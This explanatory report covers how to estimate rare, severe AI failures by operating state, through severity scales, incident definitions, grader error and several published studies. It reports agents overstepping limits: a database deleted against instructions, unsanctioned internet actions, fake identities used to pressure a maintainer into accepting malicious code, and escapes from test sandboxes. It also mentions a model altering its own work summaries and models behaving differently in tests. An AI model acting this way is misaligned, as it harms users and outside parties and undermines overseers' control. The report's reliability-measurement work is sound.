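# Detecting rare severe AI failures whose frequency and severity depend on operating state

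## Rare severe failures and the states in which they happen

Most AI failures are minor, such as a language model misreading a date or formatting a table wrongly, and somebody corrects them within minutes. Occasionally a failure does serious damage. Replit's coding assistant, for example, deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites this incident, among others, as evidence that good test results do not guarantee good behavior in use.

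Rare severe failures are hard to study, partly because a developer who runs a few thousand test tasks may see none. They may also be more common in some operating states than in others. An agent (an AI model with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages) may be harmless on five-minute tasks but dangerous on five-hour ones, or harmless until somebody gives it permission to delete files. A developer who tested it mostly on short tasks with few permissions would then get an accurate failure rate for those conditions but miss the danger in the others. The methods for testing whether a given system behaves this way come mostly from software reliability engineering and the statistics of extreme events.

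### Basic terms

An *operating state* is the set of recorded conditions under which a system runs: the model version, the length of the task, the tools and permissions, the safeguards, the number of agents and the kind of user. One model can run in many states in a day. For example, it might answer a customer's question and then rewrite a company's billing code overnight, with nobody approving the steps. The *state mix* is the share of all use that falls in each state.

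Reliability engineers have long had a near equivalent, the operational profile, which Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, defines as the probability distribution of the demands and operating conditions that a system meets in use. The associated principle is that nobody can state a program's reliability without stating its use. The same software can show very different reliability under different patterns of use, as Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. Zhao cites their example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another. Weighting these scores by task mix gives about 87% for a user with nine tasks in ten of the first kind, and about 59% for a user with the opposite mix.

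*Severity* is how much harm a failure does, measured on a stated scale or in a unit such as money or hours of repair. A *severe failure* is one whose severity exceeds a limit fixed in advance. An assessor who chooses the limit after seeing the losses can get almost any count they want. Zhao gives an example in which a hypothetical customer-support service commits to accepting a new version only if the upper 95% confidence bound on failures of severity 3 or higher is below 2.5% of billing-dispute conversations. This rule specifies the users, the unit of use and the limit before the first test.

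The *tail* of a system's distribution of failure severities is the part that holds the largest, rarest values. A tail is *heavy* if it falls off more slowly than an exponential curve, and thin otherwise. For example, two kinds of loss might each exceed 10 units one time in ten. If the first has an exponential tail, every further 10 units divides the chance by ten again, so a loss above 100 units has a chance of one in ten billion. If the second follows a power law, a common kind of heavy tail, multiplying the size by a given factor always divides the chance by the same amount. If every tenfold increase in size divides the chance by a hundred, a loss above 100 units happens one time in a thousand.

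*Tail Events and Black Swans*, from the website of Dan Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025), uses shark attacks as an example of a thin-tailed distribution and forest fires as an example of a heavy-tailed one. A shark cannot usually attack many people at once, so the worst attacks account for only a small share of all casualties, and a forecaster can probably guess the size of the next attack to the right order of magnitude. Fire spreads easily from tree to tree, so a small blaze can become a vast one. The few largest fires may account for most of the destruction, and a guess about the size of the next fire can be wrong by orders of magnitude. Measurement is needed to determine which of the two patterns an AI system's failures resemble.

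*Distribution shift* is a change in the inputs, the mix of operating states or the behaviour within a state, either between testing and deployment or over time. Hendrycks counts it among the hazards of AI because a system may behave unpredictably in conditions unlike those of its training. A shift can happen without any change to the model. For example, customers who come to trust an agent may give it longer jobs.

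### Counting severe failures state by state

Safety engineers traditionally define the risk from a hazard as the probability of an accident multiplied by its severity, and the risk of a system as the sum over its hazards. The EU's AI Act similarly defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (*Article 3*, European Commission online text). Hendrycks also gives a longer formula that includes exposure. For example, a slippery floor is more likely to cause a fall when more people walk across it.

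Applied to each operating state separately, these factors give the number of severe failures to expect in a month or any other period:

*expected severe failures = sum over states of (uses in the state) × (failure rate in the state) × (share of that state's failures above the severity limit)*

The uses are the exposure, the failure rate is the probability of an accident, and the last factor serves as the severity. The states must not overlap, and together they must cover all use. The sum holds even if failures are not independent, because averages add up even when events are linked. Independence does matter for other questions, such as the probability of a month without any severe failure.

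Without its last factor, the formula is standard. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) compute a system's failure probability by weighting the failure probability for each kind of demand by that demand's share of use. They object to average benchmark accuracy because it ignores the mix of inputs a deployed system receives. In their test, a small open model read official hazard statements off web pages. It failed in none of 20 runs on pages with a single statement and in 30 of 70 runs on pages with several, although the pages covered only nine chemicals.

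The average severity of a failure could replace the last factor. Rabanser and colleagues do something close to this when they measure how often an agent breaks a rule separately from how severe the breaches are. For severity, they average over the tasks with breaches, using weights of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Two very different agents can have the same average. For example, it is 0.5 both for an agent whose breaches are all medium and for one that commits two low breaches for every high one. A count of failures above a limit distinguishes them. But it treats a loss just over the limit the same as one a hundred times larger, so an analyst dealing with a heavy tail will want more than one limit.

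Changes can enter the formula in three places:

- The state mix can change, as when long tasks take up a larger share of use.
- The failure rate within a state can change, as when a website that an agent relies on gets a new layout and the agent begins to misread it.
- The severity of failures within a state can change, as when customers' records grow and each wrong edit takes longer to undo.

A new model version or a new permission creates a new state under the definition above, and nobody yet knows the failure rate or severities in that state. If total use grows but the mix of uses stays the same, the expected number of severe failures increases proportionally, while the failure rates don't change. The procedure that labels outputs as failures can also change, through a new scoring guide or new reviewers, and Zhao insists on separating this from changes in the service and its use.

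### An invented agent service

In this invented example, a company runs an agent service that handles 1,000,000 tasks a month, of which 95% are short and 5% are long. Short tasks fail 1 time in 1,000 and long tasks 1 time in 250. The company measures a failure's severity by the hours needed to repair it and has set a limit of 100 hours. About 0.32% of failures on long tasks exceed this limit, based on the generalized Pareto distribution, a standard formula for heavy tails. Practically no failures on short tasks exceed it. Later, long tasks grow to 20% of all tasks, while the total number of tasks and everything about the agent stay the same.

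| Invented example, per month | Tasks | Failures | Failures over 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Long tasks at 5% of use** | | | |
| Short tasks | 950,000 | 950 | about 0 |
| Long tasks | 50,000 | 200 | 0.64 |
| All tasks | 1,000,000 | 1,150 (0.115%) | 0.64 |
| **Long tasks at 20% of use** | | | |
| Short tasks | 800,000 | 800 | about 0 |
| Long tasks | 200,000 | 800 | 2.56 |
| All tasks | 1,000,000 | 1,600 (0.16%) | 2.56 |

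At first the company can expect about one severe failure every seven weeks. After the change it can expect between two and three a month. Severe failures become four times as frequent because there are four times as many long tasks, and practically all severe failures happen in long tasks. The overall failure rate rises by about two fifths, from 0.115% to 0.16%, which a manager might attribute to harder work or a bad month.

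The overall failure rate could even fall. If the company's engineers had meanwhile reduced the agent's failure rate on short tasks to 1 in 3,000, the second month would have had about 1,070 failures in total, a rate of 0.107%. A chart of the average error rate would show an improvement even though severe failures had risen fourfold.

The other two changes can produce the same fourfold rise while long tasks still make up 5% of the mix. If long tasks failed four times as often, at 1.6% instead of 0.4%, the overall failure rate would rise to 0.175%. If instead the share of long-task failures above 100 hours rose from 0.32% to 1.28%, the overall rate would stay at 0.115%, because failures would be more severe but no more frequent. The company needs to know which of the three changes has happened because each has a different remedy. It can limit long tasks, improve the agent's work on them, or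 make the agent's mistakes easier to undo.

The mix of operating states changes in real deployments, though the jump from 5% to 20% is an assumption of the example. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the best public figures, which are for Claude Code, a coding agent. The median turn, meaning the stretch the agent works before it stops, lasts about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the duration that only one turn in a thousand exceeds rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that better models were not the only cause.

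Users also supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. New users let it act without approving its steps in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users were still watching, since they interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. These data come from one product, and turn length is an imperfect measure of how much the agent does on its own. Still, someone tracking only the median turn length would have seen almost no change.

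### What an average error rate leaves out

An average error rate gives every failure the same weight, so it doesn't show which states the failures happened in or how severe they were. Severity matters even when comparing systems with the same use. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), an analysis of open-weight language models, includes two models with practically equal error rates but clearly different severity tails. For a related reason, Rabanser and colleagues exclude their safety score from their overall reliability score. An average would make an agent look acceptable if it behaved safely 99% of the time and caused catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

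The average also improves more when engineers repair frequent faults than when they repair rare ones. Zhao recounts a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in about 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred of these faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. Repairing the five-year fault first is the better choice if the failures are about equally bad, but it can be the wrong choice if the rare fault wipes a database.

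The forum post *What's Hard About Long Tails?* makes a similar point with an imagined fire insurer. The insurer faces claims of about $5 million once a year and about $25 million once a decade, with larger ones at longer intervals. After every big fire, it finds a way to prevent that sort of fire. After some decades it has eliminated 95% of the fires, but the largest have other causes and remain as likely as before, and the smaller fires that might have served as warnings are gone. Commenters on the post object that an insurer's liability has a ceiling, so no real tail is infinite, and that large technology firms have built useful software by fixing bugs as they appear. Both objections are fair, but although the insurer has far fewer fires, it is still as exposed to the worst ones as before, up to the ceiling.

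Severe failures this rare are also hard to find by testing. If the invented company tested its agent on 10,000 tasks with the original mix, it could expect 11 or 12 failures, enough for a rough estimate of the error rate, but only 0.0064 severe ones. To expect one severe failure, it would have to run about 1.6 million tasks, more than its customers submit in a month.

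## Scoring severity and recording the operating state

To estimate a tail, an analyst needs a record of each failure's harm and the operating state in which it happened. The record has to include mild failures too, because severe ones are too rare to analyse alone. An ordinary bug tracker is rarely enough, since it typically holds a priority label and a description written after the event.

### Kinds of severity scale

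The simplest severity scale is a set of ordered grades, such as low, medium and high. Reviewers can apply it quickly, and an analyst can count the failures in each grade. But the grades don't specify how much worse a high failure is than a medium one, so any average depends on the numbers assigned to them. For example, the two agents that tie under the weights of Rabanser and colleagues have different averages under weights of 1, 10 and 100. The agent with only medium breaches averages 10, and the agent with two low breaches for every high one averages 34.

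On a logarithmic scale, each step multiplies the harm by a fixed factor. The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which dates from 1990, has seven levels, each about ten times as severe as the one below. An analyst can roughly estimate an event's harm from its level and see how quickly events become rarer as harm grows. If each level had a tenth as many events as the level below, every level would contribute about the same total harm.

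INES stops at 7, however. Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 are both rated 7, although Japanese regulators estimated that Fukushima released roughly a tenth as much radioactive material as Chernobyl. On any scale with a top grade, including the 0 to 4 scale on which *ERRORQUAKE* rates language model errors, the top grade gives only a minimum severity. Two systems can have the same number of top-grade failures even if one system's worst failure did a thousand times more damage.

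A severity scale in money or repair hours has no upper limit, and analysts can add such losses, average them and fit tail distributions to them. But a death or a leak of medical records has no agreed price, and a repair bill may take months to settle. Logging raw facts, such as the records lost, the people affected and the hours worked, alongside any score lets reviewers rescore old failures if the scale changes. Reviewers who can only give a range, such as 10 to 100 hours, should record the range rather than its midpoint.

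### Official definitions of a serious incident

An assessor also needs a limit above which a failure counts as severe, and official definitions are an obvious place to look for one. The EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's online text, counts an incident or malfunction of an AI system as serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
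- "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure"
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It left this definition unchanged but postponed the requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those for recruitment or credit scoring, to December 2027 and August 2028.

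Providers of high-risk systems will have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it (Hennis, 2026, *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*). The deadline will be 10 days if somebody has died and two days if critical infrastructure has been disrupted. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a similar duty. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning as the first purpose of such reports.

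*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), has a broader definition than the AI Act. In the wording reprinted by the blog beSpacific, an AI incident is an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of AI systems leads directly or indirectly to harm. The kinds of harm resemble those in the AI Act, with the addition of breaches of labour and intellectual property rights and harm to communities, but the harm need not be serious, so a cut finger would qualify. The OECD also has draft definitions of a serious AI incident and an AI disaster, which gives an ordered severity scale with disaster as the top grade.

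Neither the Act's definition nor the OECD's basic one contains a number, so two reviewers can disagree about whether a given loss of data is serious harm to property. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An analyst may never observe a case that reaches that limit, so a company needs a lower one of its own, such as the 100 hours of repair in the invented agent service.

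It also needs to record failures that fall below every official limit. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that a swarm of its agents had used several public websites, including a dormant German wiki, as a message board. Hennis concludes that the episode meets none of the outcomes in the Act's definition, though he notes that no regulator has ruled on this. The EU code of practice that OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the episode doesn't fit cleanly into either category. An analyst who worked only from mandatory reports would probably never hear of it. Yet agents that coordinate in places where nobody expects them could do much more harm if they had more permissions.

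Many small harms can also add up. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticizes the Commission's draft guidance for assuming a single system and a single occurrence. It cites pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that reacted to one another and raised prices without explicit coordination. Similarly, if 300 agents make the same mistake and each causes half an hour of repair work, the result could be counted as one failure of 150 hours or 300 trivial ones. The assessor therefore has to choose a rule for grouping events before counting them.

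### Recording the operating state

The operating state should be recorded before anyone knows how the run turned out. The table lists the main variables for a language model or agent, and the likely error if someone fills in each one later.

| State variable | What to log at the start | What goes wrong if somebody fills it in later |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact version, standing instructions, sampling settings | The provider may have replaced the version, and nobody can tell which one ran |
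| Task length | Time or step limit, and an estimate of how long a skilled person would need | The failure itself makes the run longer or shorter |
| Tools and permissions | Every tool, and what the agent can read, change or delete | Staff withdraw permissions after an accident, so the settings look safer than they were |
| Safeguards | Active filters, monitors and approval steps | Investigators notice a missing safeguard after an accident but not in harmless runs |
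| Number of agents | How many run together and what they share | People look for other agents only when something has gone wrong |
| Kind of user | Experience, occupation, type of account | A reviewer who knows about the harm is quicker to call the user careless |
| Test or real use | Purpose of the run (some models recognise tests and behave differently in them) | Staff may relabel a run that went badly as an experiment |

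Task length is especially easy to record incorrectly. Suppose that planned length has no effect on the failure rate, but an agent that has broken something spends three hours trying to fix it. Nearly all failures will then appear among the long runs, and an analyst who uses the recorded duration will conclude that long tasks are dangerous. If an alarm instead ends bad runs early, short tasks will look dangerous. Using the planned length avoids both errors because a failure can't affect it.

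Some conditions change during a run, for instance when a user gives an agent permission to delete files halfway through a task. The log should record each change and its time, so that an analyst can split the run there and assign a failure to the state in effect just before the failure occurred.

The log also has to cover runs without failures, or a random sample of them taken at a known rate. Otherwise the analyst can't calculate a failure rate. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. One describes an unreleased model that altered the summaries it used to continue its own work. OpenAI found 27 instances of this, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. The fault would be common if the model had done 2,700 runs and very rare if it had done 27 million. OpenAI warned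 that the reports do not reflect how often misalignment occurs, so an analyst can use them to learn what can go wrong but not to compare operating states.

### Near misses and interrupted harm

A *near miss* is a failure that could have done harm but did none, for example because a permission check blocked an agent's command to delete a folder. The OECD paper keeps potential harm separate from actual harm. INES puts both on one scale, so an event that releases no radioactive material can still reach level 3 if enough of a plant's safety layers have failed. This works for informing the public, but it would distort a tail estimate because a level 3 event may or may not have caused damage. A failure log should therefore have one field for the actual loss, which is zero for a near miss, and another for the range of losses reviewers think would have followed. It should also record whether a safeguard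 or luck prevented the harm.

Near misses are much more common than accidents, so they can give an early estimate of the accident rate. If agents attempt 300 destructive commands a month and the permission check misses 1 in 1,000, the company should expect an accident about every three months. This assumes the check works as well on those commands as it did in the tests that produced the 1-in-1,000 figure.

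Sometimes a person or a safeguard stops the harm partway. Suppose an engineer interrupts an agent that is deleting customer files, and the repair takes 40 hours. That is the complete loss if the analyst is forecasting losses under the same supervision, but only a lower bound on the loss without the engineer. Statisticians call a loss *censored* when they know only a lower bound for it. A failure in the top grade of a severity scale is censored in the same sense. The log should contain the loss up to the interruption, the time of the interruption, who or what stopped the agent, and what else the agent could have reached.

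In an invented example, three failures run their course and cause 2, 5 and 9 hours of damage, while engineers stop two others after 20 and 40 hours of damage. Leaving out the stopped failures gives an average of 5.3 hours, and treating them as complete gives 15.2 hours. The standard method chooses the probability distribution that makes the five records most likely. It uses the probability density at the recorded damage for each completed failure, and the probability of damage greater than the recorded amount for each stopped one. For an exponential distribution, the estimated average is the total hours divided by the number of completed failures, or 76 / 3 = 25.3 hours.

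Even 25 hours may be too low, because engineers are more likely to step in when a failure looks dangerous, and the method assumes that the decision to stop a failure is unrelated to how large the loss would have become. Interruptions can also be more frequent in some states than in others. For example, experienced users of Claude Code interrupted it more often than new users. If some of those interruptions cut failures short, the recorded losses of the two groups are not directly comparable.

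### Errors made by the grader

With millions of outputs, the first *grader* to decide which ones are failures is usually another AI model. When failures are rare, even a very accurate grader can flag far more good outputs than failures. For example, if 1 output in 100,000 is a failure, a grader that catches 90% of failures but also flags 1 good output in 1,000 will flag about 111 good outputs for every failure it catches.

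| In a million outputs | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 failures | 9 | 1 |
| 999,990 good outputs | about 1,000 | about 998,990 |

Fewer than 1 flag in 100 is a real failure, so an analyst who counted every flag as a failure would overestimate the failure rate a hundredfold.

The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for medical screening tests. Flags come from failures that the grader catches and from good outputs that it flags by mistake, so an analyst who knows both of the grader's rates can work backwards to the true failure rate:

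*failure rate = (flag rate − false flag rate) / (catch rate − false flag rate)*

In the example, this gives (0.001009 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001), or about 0.00001, which is correct. But the calculation depends on a small difference between two much larger numbers. Chance typically moves the number of flags by about 32 in either direction, several times the nine flags that come from real failures. In roughly four samples out of ten, there would be fewer than 1,000 flags, and the formula would give a negative failure rate.

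A small error in the false flag rate is just as damaging. If the grader really flags 1.1 good outputs in 1,000 and the analyst assumes 1, the formula gives about 121 failures per million instead of 10. To measure the false flag rate to within about 5 per million, the analyst would have to run the grader on about 40 million outputs already known to be good. An error in the catch rate matters much less. If the catch rate is 80% and the analyst assumes 90%, the estimate falls only from 10 to about 9.

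The grader's error rates may also depend on the operating state, since a longer transcript has more passages to misread. If false flags double to 2 in 1,000 on long transcripts, a million long tasks produce about 2,009 flags and a million short ones about 1,009, even though both fail equally often. Correcting both counts with the short-task false flag rate makes the discrepancy worse, because the estimate for long tasks becomes about 1,120 failures per million, over a hundred times the true number. The analyst therefore has to measure the grader's error rates separately on transcripts from each state.

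At such low rates, it is more practical to have people check every flag. At ten minutes each, 1,009 flags take about 170 hours. If the reviewers make no mistakes, they confirm nine failures, and dividing by the 90% catch rate gives an estimate of ten. But reviewers who wrongly confirm 1% of the false flags add about ten failures that never happened. Checking flags also can't find the one failure the grader missed, and a random check of 10,000 unflagged outputs has only a 1% chance of including it. To measure the catch rate, testers usually have to plant failures, and planted failures may be easier to spot than real ones.

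Graders who score severity can distort the tail in the same way. The invented agent service starts with 1,150 failures a month, of which an average of 0.64 take more than 100 hours to repair. If a grader wrongly scores 1% of the others above that limit, the log gains 11 or 12 false severe failures a month. That is few enough for somebody to check each one against the actual repair hours.

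## What is known about how failures change with capability, task and conditions

Researchers have measured how often AI systems fail, how bad the failures are, and how much a system's behaviour varies when it repeats the same task. Most studies cover only one of these.

### How bad factual errors are

In *ERRORQUAKE*, a June 2026 preprint, the independent researcher Jason Wang measured how severe language models' factual errors are. Wang gave 21 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) the same 10,000 questions across eight subjects and five difficulty levels. Two other language models graded each answer from 0 to 4 in half-point steps. A wrong year for a major event scores 2, a wrong central claim scores 3, and an invented law or court case scores 4.

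Wang summarises each model's tail with a slope called *b*, which comes from the study of earthquakes. If N(m) is the number of errors rated m or higher, then

*log₁₀ N(m) = a − b × m*

Here *a* sets the overall number of errors, and *b* sets how quickly they become rarer towards the top of the scale. Each further point cuts the number of errors to a tenth if *b* is 1, but only to about a third if *b* is 0.5, so a small *b* means a heavy tail. Seismologists can convert *b* into energy because earthquake magnitudes are logarithmic. But a point on Wang's scale has no fixed relation to harm, so *b* describes the spread of grades and can't be converted into losses.

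Of the 210 possible pairs of models, Wang counts 85 with error rates within five percentage points of each other but clearly different slopes (non-overlapping 95% confidence intervals). That count uses what Wang calls human-consensus scores, and it falls to 31 with the model graders' scores. The lower figure is safer to rely on, because Wang mentions human-consensus scores for 186,521 answers, but the three human raters scored only 519, about 35 for each of 15 models.

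The preprint's main example compares DeepSeek-V3.2 with Ministral-14B. Both made some error in about 59% of their answers, but their slopes are 0.66 and 1.12. With each further point of severity, the number of errors falls by a factor of about 4.5 for DeepSeek and 13 for Ministral. These slopes suggest that DeepSeek makes far more of the worst errors, but Wang's own counts, from the model graders, don't support that.

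| Errors per million answers, by minimum severity | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 150,125 | 69,424 | 11,028 | 4,261 | 501 |
| Ministral-14B | 208,218 | 99,975 | 18,291 | 4,260 | 752 |

Ministral made as many errors rated 3.0 or higher as DeepSeek and more errors at every other level, although the last column is based on only two actual errors for one model and three for the other. The slopes are misleading because they cover different parts of the scale. Wang's procedure sets a separate threshold for each model and ignores the errors below it. In the fits to all 10,000 questions, the threshold is 0.5 for DeepSeek, low enough to include every error, and 2.5 for Ministral.

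A comparison that doesn't use slopes better supports Wang's broader claim. Among pairs of models with similar error rates, 58 differ significantly in how often they make errors rated 3.0 or higher, even after correcting for the large number of tests. For example, Gemma-3-4B had a somewhat lower error rate than Qwen3-Next-80B (56% against 61%) but made 371 errors rated 3.0 or higher. Qwen3-Next-80B made only 106, even counting all errors rated 2.5 or higher.

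Severe errors also tend to differ in kind from mild ones. The human raters classified 71% of the mildest errors as failures to recall a fact correctly and none as fabrications. Fabrications made up 39% of the errors rated 2 to 4, and failures of recall only 14%. A developer who improves a model's recall of dates and names may therefore remove many mild errors but few severe ones.

### Model size and the choice of threshold

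Wang also reports that, among 14 dense models (models that use all their parameters for every word they produce), larger ones have heavier upper tails. The rank correlation between size and the slope b is −0.56, where −1 would mean that b always fell as size rose. With scores based on the human ratings, the correlation is −0.86 across 11 models.

The result reverses when every model has the same, lower threshold. The correlation is +0.84 with a threshold of 1.5 and +0.79 with 0.5, so larger models appear to have lighter tails. Wang argues that both results are real because, as severity increases, larger models' errors at first become rarer more quickly than small models' errors do, but more slowly near the top of the scale.

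But part of the original correlation probably comes from the choice of threshold. Gemma-2-27B and Seed-OSS-36B, two of the largest dense models, have the smallest slopes, 0.62 and 0.57. Both slopes are unchanged at a threshold of 0.5, so for these two models the supposed upper tail includes every error. Llama-3.2-3B, one of the smallest models, has a slope of 1.05 by the original procedure but only 0.29 at a threshold of 0.5. So over the same range, the small model has a much heavier tail than either large one. "Estimating a tail from few severe failures" covers how to choose a threshold.

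Small models made severe errors more often than large ones. Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B made between 50,000 and 65,000 errors rated 3.0 or higher per million answers, while every model with more than 10 billion parameters made fewer than 10,000. Someone who switched from one of these small models to a large one for the same factual questions should expect fewer severe errors, whatever the right slope is.

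### From easy questions to hard ones

Wang also tested whether mild errors on easy questions can predict severe errors on hard ones. Following a preregistered plan, Wang fitted each model's slope to its errors on the two easiest levels and predicted how many errors rated 3.0 or higher it would make on the two hardest. The forecast was too low for 17 of the 21 models and too high for none. It ranked the models somewhat better than chance, but the correlation between predicted and actual counts was 0.44, below the 0.75 Wang had set as the standard for success.

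The average slope was almost the same on easy questions (0.92) as on hard ones (0.96). The forecasts failed because harder questions produced more errors at every level of severity. For example, if hard questions produce five times as many errors at each level, the slope stays the same and a forecast from easy questions is five times too low. Similarly, a company that knows the shape of the tail for an agent on short tasks may be unable to predict how many severe failures to expect on long tasks without at least some data from them.

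The study has several weaknesses that affect these results:

- The scale stops at 4, so Wang can test for a heavy tail only within that range.
- The model graders agreed only moderately. The reliability of their averaged scores is 0.55, where 1 is perfect.
- The graders were too harsh. In a pilot with 100 answers, they caught every answer that a human rated 3.0 or higher, but fewer than a quarter of the answers they rated that high deserved it.
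- The second grader often failed on answers from small models, which makes comparisons by size less certain.
- Merging the nine grades into five almost destroys the ranking of models by slope.
- The largest dense model has 36 billion parameters, and there are no reasoning models or proprietary frontier models.

The graders were harsh, so the counts per million are probably several times too high. Comparisons between models are also less reliable because the graders were harsher on some models than others. An audit of answers graded 2.0 found that between 15% and 55% of the grades were too harsh, depending on the model. The questions have short factual answers, so a severe error here means a badly misleading answer. A high error rate on such questions doesn't show whether an agent would also delete the wrong files.

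### How unpredictable failures are

A system that fails in the same way every time is easier to test than one that fails differently on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this difference by giving models the same question at least 30 times. They divided the average error into two parts:

*error = bias² + variance*

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how widely the answers scatter around their average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its answers vary but are right on average.

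Suppose two agents estimate a bill, and the correct amount is $100. The first answers $110 every time, so its squared bias is 100 and its variance and error-incoherence are both 0. The second answers $90 half the time and $110 the other half. Its average is correct, so its bias is 0, its variance is 100 and its error-incoherence is 1. The two agents have the same average squared error, but subtracting $10 from every answer would help only the first.

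For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a probability-based version of this formula. For programming tasks, they recorded which of a task's automatic tests each attempt passed. They tested three frontier models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini) and the open-weight Qwen3 family.

Error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of its actions, in every model and on every kind of task. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so difficulty could explain this. But even among attempts at the same question, those with longer than usual reasoning were clearly more incoherent, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones. The same was true of programming attempts with more actions than usual.

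These comparisons don't prove that longer reasoning causes scatter. Giving models a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy, and it slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. An attempt may instead become long because the model is uncertain or has stopped making progress. This is another reason to record a task's planned length separately from the time or steps a run took.

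The results for model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were equally or less coherent, but this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small models of different sizes learned to imitate a procedure that moves step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models had less error, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so the remaining error was more incoherent.

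Error-incoherence can therefore rise even as total error falls. For example, if a model's squared bias falls from 8 to 1 and its variance from 2 to 1, its total error falls from 10 to 2, while its error-incoherence rises from 20% to 50%. The measure also doesn't show how severe failures are. If both invented agents estimated a $100 million bill and were wrong by $10 million, their error-incoherence would still be 0 and 1.

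A single test attempt can easily miss an inconsistent failure. If an agent deletes the wrong folder in one out of 30 attempts, a single attempt has a 3% chance of revealing this and 30 attempts have a 64% chance. Averaging several answers can reduce variance, which fell in inverse proportion to group size when Hägele and colleagues averaged groups of up to 32 answers from o4-mini. But averaging can't undo an action the agent has already taken, such as deleting a folder.

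### Agents that went beyond the limits of their tests

Evidence on severe misbehaviour by agents comes mainly from cybersecurity tests. These tests often use a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network that an agent tries to break into. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on two cyber ranges in 122 runs. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

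| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to press a volunteer maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, so the figures measure how often agents misbehaved and, roughly, how bad the result could have been. They include no losses that could be used to estimate the tail of the loss distribution.

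If both models had the same true rate, a split between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time, but that figure assumes the runs were independent, and they were not. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The only GPT-5.6 Sol run on the list involved an access token that another company's agent had left in public (OpenAI, 2026), so a test with GPT-5.6 Sol alone might have produced no unsanctioned actions.

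The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond the task's limits. The instructions specified which networks to attack but not how the agent could use the internet. Any of these conditions could have contributed to the misbehavior, but the faulty prompt can't be the full explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. AISI didn't set up the runs to compare conditions, so they can't be used to estimate how much difference the filters or the internet access made.

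A setup mistake in another test shows how conditions can change the severity of a failure without changing the agent's behavior. Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, told models to attack a fictional target and said they had no internet access. The models did have access, and the target shared its name with a real website. According to OpenAI, a model broke into the real site, apparently treating it as part of the simulation. The same actions would have been harmless in the isolated environment the testers intended.

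Also in July, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, disclosed a breach by autonomous agents. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that OpenAI later confirmed the agents had broken out of one of its internal cybersecurity tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack, after agents had begun to exchange messages on an unauthorised board. Because the agents communicated so much, the incident is closer to one very large failure than to 700 separate ones. It shows that such a failure is possible with many agents and a hard test, but not how often one would happen under other conditions.

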